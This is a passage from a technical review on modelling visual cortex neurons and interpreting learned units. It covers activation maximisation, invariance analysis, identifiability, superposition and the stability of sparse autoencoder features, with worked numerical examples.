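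*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) fine-tunes the first layer of ConvNeXt, an image-recognition architecture, on recordings from macaques. The correlation between predicted and average responses to held-out images exceeded 0.4 for 438 V1 neurons, or 84% of those recorded. In V4, an area further along the visual pathway, 52% of neurons passed the same threshold.

These scores are hard to compare with those of the density models:

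| Model | What it learned from | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meszéna and colleagues, without the task prior | Natural images | Orientation bins in untrained mice, seven gratings | 0.91 |
| Ding and colleagues | Recordings from V1 | Single mouse neurons, 100 photographs | Median 0.71, noise-corrected |
| *Letting the neural code speak* | An image network fine-tuned on recordings | Single macaque neurons, held-out images | Above 0.4 for 84% of neurons |

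The highest score comes from the easiest test, predicting the average response of many similarly tuned neurons to seven gratings. A model needs little more than correct orientation tuning to do this. Predicting a single neuron's response to a new photograph is harder because the response depends on everything in the neuron's receptive field. A fair comparison would fit the same kind of readout to each model, using the same neurons and images. None of these scores are for the HPoT or independent subspace analysis.

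A network trained on recordings does not explain why the cortex developed such neurons, even if it is very accurate. If a density model that learned only from images came close to the same accuracy, that would support the idea that image statistics shape V1.

Networks trained to recognise objects fall between these cases, since they learn from human labels but not from neural recordings. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared the population geometry of 37 models with that of inferotemporal cortex in people and monkeys. Models that categorised objects better tended to match the cortex better. However, object categories matter much more in inferotemporal cortex than in V1, and the study predates the β-VAE.

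In V1, the benefit of recognition training is less clear. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) uses population geometry from two sets of human brain scans and reports that the ranking of trained and untrained networks depends on how responses are normalised. For example, subtracting the average response can greatly change how similar two responses appear. If two images produce responses of (10, 1) and (10, −1) in a pair of units, their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

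The paper also examined how closely the response pattern for each image resembles the average pattern. A measure based on this resemblance predicted V1 scores with a rank correlation of 0.97 for one group of trained and untrained networks, and 0.79 for standard image-recognition networks. A high geometry score may therefore reflect one broad property of the responses more than a match in detailed features.

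### Images that should leave a response unchanged

Another kind of test identifies changes to an image that do not affect a neuron's response. Finding the one image that excites the neuron most is not enough, because the search ends at a single Gabor patch whether the cell is simple or complex, as *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) points out. Ding and colleagues therefore designed a varied set of exciting images for each mouse neuron.

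Mice have poor eyesight, so a neuron might respond equally to two images because the animal cannot tell them apart. To check this, the team tried to identify which of two images a mouse had seen from the activity of the whole recorded population. The median accuracy was 80%, against 50% by chance, so V1 carried information about the difference between the images that was missing from the single neuron's response.

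Other controls tested whether any image close to the neuron's preferred image would have worked. Versions of the preferred image changed in random directions produced only 55% of the response to the designed images, even though they were closer to the preferred image. Natural patches that were equally close produced 63%. The designed images also stayed similar when the team changed the starting image, the network's architecture or the measure of difference between images.

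Many of the neurons tolerate shifts in only one part of the receptive field, unlike a classical complex cell. Images made entirely from random crops of one texture produced 31% of the response to the original designs. Images with a fixed pattern in one part of the field and random texture crops in the rest produced 86%.

Both the variable and fixed parts of a neuron's favourite image contributed to its response. Removing the variable part reduced the response to 33%, and removing the fixed part reduced it to 74%. An index of partial shift invariance had a median of 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells.

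A neuron like this could easily pass the grating test for a complex cell. Suppose, as a simplification, that its response is the sum of the two parts, where the variable part is a constant 1 and the fixed part is max(0, cos φ). F1/F0 is then 0.38, well within the complex range, even though the response falls to half its peak once per cycle.

Image synthesis can only find invariances that the network has learned. Showing the images to the animal confirms that they excite the neuron, but it cannot reveal other effective images that the network missed. The team also chose many of the tested neurons for their high predicted invariance, although the findings held in a random sample of neurons whose responses were reliable and well predicted.

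The accompanying evidence for a hierarchy is statistically significant but modest. Invariance, measured by the diversity index, increased by an average of 0.16 from a neuron to its synaptic partners, and by 0.14 from a neuron to nearby neurons that it could have contacted but did not. The analysis covered the outputs of only 19 neurons.

Units in models that pool squared filter outputs, such as the HPoT, respond equally to an image and its negative, so no part of their receptive fields can require a pattern of fixed polarity. The HPoT can therefore reproduce the phase invariance of a textbook complex cell, but not the two-part receptive fields found in many mouse neurons.

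## Can a single learned unit be read on its own?

A learned unit may be easy to describe even if no neuron behaves like it. A good description predicts the unit's response to new images, and it should still apply after retraining from another random start. The filters of the product of Student-t model (PoT) look like the easiest case because each filter's output is a weighted sum of pixels, so a picture of the weights specifies the response completely.

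But knowing how a filter responds does not explain what it contributes to the model. The 5 to 10% of PoT filters that Osindero and colleagues left out of their comparison with simple cells have no known role, although each adds a term to the energy function, as the Gabor-like filters do. Their contribution could be tested by deleting one and measuring how much worse the model becomes at removing noise. The detached units of Yun and colleagues passed a similar test even though an image reconstructed from these units alone shows no visible features, so a unit can be useful even if its picture is blank or unrecognisable.

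### Filters and basis functions

Pictures of PoT units show filters, the patterns used to compute the units' responses, whereas pictures of sparse coding units usually show basis functions, the patterns the units add to an image. In an overcomplete model, two units with identical pictures can respond differently.

Osindero and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme example, in which 11 units have overlapping patterns and the input exactly matches one unit's pattern. If the patterns are filters, the matching unit responds most strongly, but units with similar patterns also respond. If they are basis functions with a sparse prior, the most probable explanation of the input uses only the matching unit.

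A smaller version needs only three patterns, drawn as arrows of length one in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Suppose sparse coding minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For inputs of length one, the responses are:

| Direction of the input | Filter outputs (0°, 30°, 60°) | Sparse coefficients (0°, 30°, 60°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00, 0.87, 0.50 | 0.90, 0, 0 |
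| 15° | 0.97, 0.97, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.46, 0 |
| 30° | 0.87, 1.00, 0.87 | 0, 0.90, 0 |

When the input moves from 30 to 15 degrees, the output of the middle filter falls by 3%, but the middle sparse coefficient falls by almost half because the unit at 0 degrees now accounts for part of the input. A picture of a basis function therefore shows what the unit contributes when it is active, but predicting when it will be active also requires knowing the other units.

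Osindero and colleagues saw two advantages in the PoT's arrangement. Its responses change only slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas in a highly overcomplete sparse coding model, a small change might abruptly switch activity from one unit to another. The PoT's responses may also be less affected by neural noise because several units carry similar information. The team left open which arrangement better describes the visual system.

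### Searching for a unit's best image

Units in deeper layers have no single set of pixel weights to display. One shortcut is to add up the first-layer filters, each weighted by the strength of its connection to the deeper unit. The sparse deep belief network's corner detectors were displayed this way. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out that this picture ignores the nonlinearity between the layers. It can also mislead if it includes only the few strongest connections.

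They proposed activation maximisation instead, which searches for the image

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h is the unit's total input and ρ is the typical length of a training image. The search starts from random pixels, changes them in the direction that increases h fastest, rescales the image to length ρ and repeats. Without the fixed length, the search could keep increasing h just by raising the contrast. For a first-layer unit, the result is simply the filter.

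Erhan and colleagues tried this on a deep belief network and on stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted ones. Both models had three layers and were trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. Each pattern mainly activated the unit it was made for. On natural patches, the deep belief network's second layer produced gratings, and the autoencoder's upper layers produced some corners.

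The researchers compared images produced by activation maximisation with samples drawn from the deep belief network while one unit was held on. For digits, the average sample usually looked like a whole digit, while activation maximisation produced something closer to a part. The average sample includes everything that tends to accompany the unit's activity, so the part may describe the unit itself more accurately. But the researchers had no objective measure for choosing between the methods.

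Both methods failed on patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Different starting points led to different images, and the average of the samples was no longer meaningful. The good results on smaller patches may therefore reflect how simple those patches are.

### What a best image leaves out

Even when every search ends at the same image, the unit may respond almost as strongly to very different ones. Suppose a pool takes two perpendicular filters of length one, f₁ and f₂, squares their outputs and adds them with weights of 1 and 0.9. For the image cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂, the response is

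cos² θ + 0.9 sin² θ.

Activation maximisation ends at f₁ or its negative, where the response is 1. The response to f₂ is 0.9, and images in between give responses from 0.9 to 1. If f₁ and f₂ are Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, the unit is almost perfectly phase invariant, yet its best image shows only one phase. If f₁ and f₂ had equal weights, every phase would give the same response, so there would be no single best image.

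Researchers can recover some of this missing information by measuring how quickly the response falls as the image moves away from the best one, x⁺. Let g be the response, H the matrix of its second derivatives at x⁺, and v a direction of length one perpendicular to x⁺. If all images have length one, turning x⁺ towards v by a small angle θ changes the response by about

½θ² (vᵀHv − x⁺·∇g).

Because the second term is the same for every v, the eigenvectors of H, restricted to directions perpendicular to x⁺, can be ordered by how much a change along each one reduces the response. In the example, turning towards f₂ reduces the response by 0.1θ², while turning towards a pattern outside the pool reduces it by θ².

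Berkes and Wiskott introduced this analysis for quadratic units, and Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* extends it to other kinds of response. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* applies it to a network pretrained with topographic ICA. The image that produced one unit's strongest response looked like a Gabor filter. The five directions of change to this image that reduced the response least included shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The change that reduced it most rotated the pattern's edges in opposite directions, which suggests that the unit's response depends on the edges being parallel.

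Units in the same kind of network with random weights could also have grating-like best images, but the changes they tolerated were often messy mixtures. These invariance directions therefore showed an effect of training that might be missed by looking only at the best images.

The second derivatives describe the unit's response only near the best image. Erhan's *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training* describes tools for visualising the wider set of images to which an upper-layer unit is invariant. In *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2016) searched at fixed angles from the best image, up to 90 degrees, for the images that gave the strongest and weakest responses at each angle.

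They applied this to 3,200 units from random networks with one convolutional layer and 3,200 from those with two. In the examples displayed, the images that preserved a unit's response differed mostly in phase for the one-layer networks and showed elaborate changes of shape for the two-layer networks. A striking sequence of images is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned anything. The cleaner invariances in these one-layer networks may come from convolution, which pools shifted copies of one filter. Stanford's tiled networks can pool different filters, so their random units do not get phase invariance from weight sharing alone.

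In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena (2018) searched for a varied set of images that excite each unit. Ding and colleagues later did the same for mouse neurons. In early layers of the image-recognition network VGG-19, some units had nearly perfect phase invariance, and others tolerated smooth local distortions. The corresponding layers of another network, ResNet-50, behaved differently.

### Object parts and a face unit

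Learned units are easiest to name when they resemble objects or their parts. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) trained a density model that applies the same filters at every image position. Its first layer learned edges from natural scenes. They then trained two more layers on photographs from one category at a time, such as faces, without marking where the objects were. When visualized, the second-layer units resembled object parts, and the third-layer units resembled larger parts or whole objects.

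The team also measured how well single units distinguished the training category from two others, using the area under the precision–recall curve. The maximum score is 1, and a unit no better than chance would score about 0.33 if the three categories were equally common.

| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

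These scores are better evidence for naming a unit after a category than after a part, because a unit could separate faces from cars without responding to noses in particular. The researchers also supplied much of the category information by training each network on one kind of object. When they trained a network on four categories together, some second-layer units represented parts shared between categories, and third-layer units were again more specific.

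Another experiment hid the left half of a face. With a single pass upwards from the image, the second layer responded little to the hidden side. When the third layer could send information back, the second layer filled in much of the missing structure. This shows that the third-layer units carry information about how the parts of a face fit together, but it does not show what any single unit represents.

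In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tried to learn a face detector without this selection of images. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. A separate face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of patches sampled from these frames. The network has three blocks, each of which filters its input, pools the squared outputs and normalises the result. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on the pooled outputs, as in a version of topographic ICA.

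The researchers tested every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces, and reported the unit that separated faces from other images best.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |
| Best unit without the normalisation layers | 78.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters sampled from the training set | 74% |
| Best unit after removing images with detected faces from training | 72.5% |
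| Best unit in a one-layer network | 71% |
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |

Removing faces from the training images lowered the unit's accuracy by nine percentage points, which is good evidence that its selectivity came from training on faces. The synthetic image and the test images that activated it most also showed faces. In small tests with ten faces or face sequences, the unit still responded when the face was shifted or resized, or when the head was rotated.

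"Face unit" is still a rough description. At 81.7% accuracy, the unit misclassified about 6,770 images. If these errors were split evenly between missed faces and false alarms, the unit would find 74% of the faces, and 26% of the images it picked out would contain no face. The 81.7% accuracy is also somewhat optimistic, because the team used the test images to choose both the unit and the best of 20 response thresholds.

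### What the data can determine

Naming a learned unit is of little use if an equally good model contains different units. A model is identifiable if its assumptions and the data determine its units uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as their order, sign or scale.

Pooled units may not be individually identifiable. As in independent subspace analysis, rotating two filters with equal pooling weights within the plane they span leaves the pooled output unchanged. For example, filter outputs of 3 and 4 give a pooled output of 9 + 16 = 25. After a 45-degree rotation, the outputs become 4.95 and 0.71, which give 24.5 + 0.5 = 25. The pool measures how much of the image lies in that plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane gives the same value. The data can therefore determine the pool's response but not which two filters produce it.

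Unequal weights w₁ and w₂ change this. Rotating filters with outputs y₁ and y₂ by an angle θ then introduces a term

2(w₁ − w₂) sin θ cos θ · y₁y₂,

which generally alters the response. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the same outputs give 17 before the rotation and 24.75 after it. The members of a pool can thus be identifiable in principle, but if the weights are nearly equal, the data will distinguish poorly between rotated versions.

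In ordinary ICA, the components are identifiable if they are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and they produced the data through an invertible linear mixture. Two Gaussian components would be ambiguous because independent Gaussians of equal variance have a circular joint distribution, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotation does change the joint distribution of heavy-tailed components such as Laplace variables. Rotating two independent Laplace variables of equal variance by 45 degrees reduces the excess kurtosis of each from 3 to 1.5, so the rotation can be detected from the data. A complete PoT is a form of ICA, so the same result applies to it.

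The theorem assumes that independent components produced the data. This is false for photographs, because the squared outputs remain correlated. Training may also stop at a solution that is only locally best, as Osindero and colleagues acknowledge, so even models that are identifiable in theory must be retrained from several starting points.

### Nonlinear models need more assumptions

A nonlinear model's units can be changed in many more ways without changing the density it assigns to images. If two hidden units z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, we can treat their values as a point in the plane and rotate it around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The distribution is uniform around every circle centered on the origin, so the new coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians. If the network that produces the image first undoes the rotation,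 every image keeps the same density, although the new units mix the old ones differently at each distance.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that independence alone does not make nonlinear components unique. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result for disentangling. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random start and training settings often affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

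The theorem allows disentangling to succeed when the model or the data provide additional constraints, so it does not conflict with the β-VAE whose units matched single face neurons. One such constraint comes from the noise that most variational autoencoders add when they encode an image. This noise is independent for each unit, and rotating the units would generally correlate it. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that using independent noise favours particular axes. This helps to explain why disentangling can work in practice, but it does not guarantee that the favoured axes are the meaningful ones.

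Some other assumptions do restore uniqueness. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used changes in the components' statistics over time. For example, suppose two components have variances of 1 and 4 in one stretch of video, and 4 and 1 in another. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the covariance of the new components is 1.5 in the first stretch and −1.5 in the second. The average over both stretches is zero, so the dependence between the rotated components is visible only when the stretches are analysed separately.

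*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) generalised the idea to any additional observed variable, such as time or a class label, that changes the components' distributions in enough different ways. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2021) instead showed that, under the model's other assumptions, the original axes are identifiable if most properties of a scene stay nearly constant between frames while a few change a lot. The paper also reported such sparse changes in natural video. A density model of single photographs cannot use this information.

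### Units that mix features

Even a perfectly reproducible unit may have no simple description. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how mixing can be useful when there are more features than units and each feature is rarely present. In a minimal example, three features share two units by pointing in directions 120 degrees apart:

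| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit stands for one feature, but projecting the two responses onto A's direction gives 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is. Setting negative values to zero therefore recovers A exactly. If A and B occur together, each is recovered at half strength, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together.

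In this example, the directions are what should be interpreted, and the unit axes are incidental. This is a serious objection to reading units one by one, but it applies more to some models than others. An overcomplete PoT or sparse coding model has room for more features than input dimensions, so its features need to share units less than those in a narrow layer of a large network.

The same work also contains the best case for interpreting single units. Olah and colleagues argue that a family of units in InceptionV1 detects curves. Both real and synthetic images that strongly activate these units contain curves, the units' responses change as expected when a curve rotates, and the connections from earlier layers assemble curves from shorter lines. Later layers combine the units to detect circles and other shapes. Writing the connections by hand can also produce similar detectors. Each check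 could have failed independently, so together they are much stronger evidence than the images that most activate a unit.

### Whether people can predict the responses

The usual argument for synthetic images is that they help separate causes from coincidences. If all the photographs that activate a unit show boats on water, the cause could be the boat or the water. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimising an image can show which it is, because optimisation adds only what drives the response.

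Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% by chance.

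Someone can choose correctly in this task by recognising anything that accompanies the true cause, so it does not test causes directly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore covered part of a photograph in one of two places and asked participants which cover would change the unit's response more. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images, 68% with synthetic ones and 66 to 67% with the alternatives, which included natural photographs. Synthetic images helped people predict the effect of an intervention, but not substantially more than the alternatives did.

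*Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes networks built to behave normally on photographs but produce arbitrary, misleading pictures during activation maximisation. It also reports that ordinary networks process synthetic images and photographs along noticeably different paths through their layers. Even an image that does maximise a unit's activation can therefore reflect behaviour that natural images rarely or never evoke.

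All three studies used networks trained on object labels, so their percentages do not apply to the HPoT or other density models, but the same tests could be used on those models. Researchers could show people the filters in a pool, or the images that it responds to most strongly, and ask which of two new patches produces the larger response. For early units with simple tuning, a fitted formula would probably predict responses better than a person, and it would also describe the units precisely.

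### Privileged axes

If features could lie in any direction, the axes of individual neurons would not be special. Two brains could then contain the same information even if each neuron in one corresponded to a mixture of neurons in the other. If similar tuning recurs across brains, some axes are special.

We can test whether a single learned unit can be read on its own by comparing the tuning of individual units across two systems and checking whether a random rotation makes the match worse, much as random mixing did for the face neurons. Linear readouts and comparisons of population geometry cannot test this because a rotation does not affect them.

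Khosla, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Representational Axes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that both brains and deep networks consistently favour certain axes in vision and hearing. The axes of networks trained on natural inputs also partly aligned with those of sensory cortex. The researchers suggest that such axes can reduce wiring and help a system generalise. These findings support studying how individual units are tuned, but an axis can recur across brains and networks without matching a human concept.

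Density models differ in how much they favour particular axes. The PoT applies its heavy-tailed penalty to each filter output separately, so rotating the filters usually changes the density. The density of TDVAE, the variational autoencoder with texture units, favours no particular axes in the upper layer, although the encoder may still favour some.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

If single units are mixtures, researchers can try to find better axes. A sparse autoencoder takes a network's responses x and computes

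z = max(0, Ax + b) and x̂ = Dz + c.

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of z active, and z usually has many more entries than x. This is close to sparse coding applied to a network's responses instead of to pixels. As with filters and basis functions, the row of A that determines when a feature is active may differ from the column of D that gives the pattern it contributes.

Sparse autoencoder features are often easier to name than the original units, but retraining can produce different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. An older design that penalizes total activity was more stable than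 one that allows a fixed number of active features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the network's responses, but not a complete list of what the network uses.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger autoencoders contain some features that smaller ones lack, as well as finer versions of features the smaller ones already have. When they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first, it split many of them into parts. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into components related to scientists, Germany and fame.

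Sparsity can cause features to merge. Suppose a network represents a dog as p + d and a cat as p + c, where p, d and c are perpendicular vectors of length one for "animal", "dog" and "cat". A sparse autoencoder with a feature for each vector needs two active features per image, with a total activity of 2. With the features (p + d)/√2 and (p + c)/√2, it needs only one per image, with an activity of 1.41. This sparser solution reconstructs both animals perfectly but has no separate feature for "animal", even if the network uses that direction. If there are many more species than available features, the autoencoder may do better with a general "animal" feature.

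Other researchers think the instability is partly a problem of method. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, chose a suitable design and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different training runs, where 1 is a perfect match. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, worked on vision models and restricted each feature's pattern to weighted averages of real responses, which made the features considerably more stable across runs. Part of the stability comes from the restriction itself, so they also tested whether the features recovered known structure in the data.
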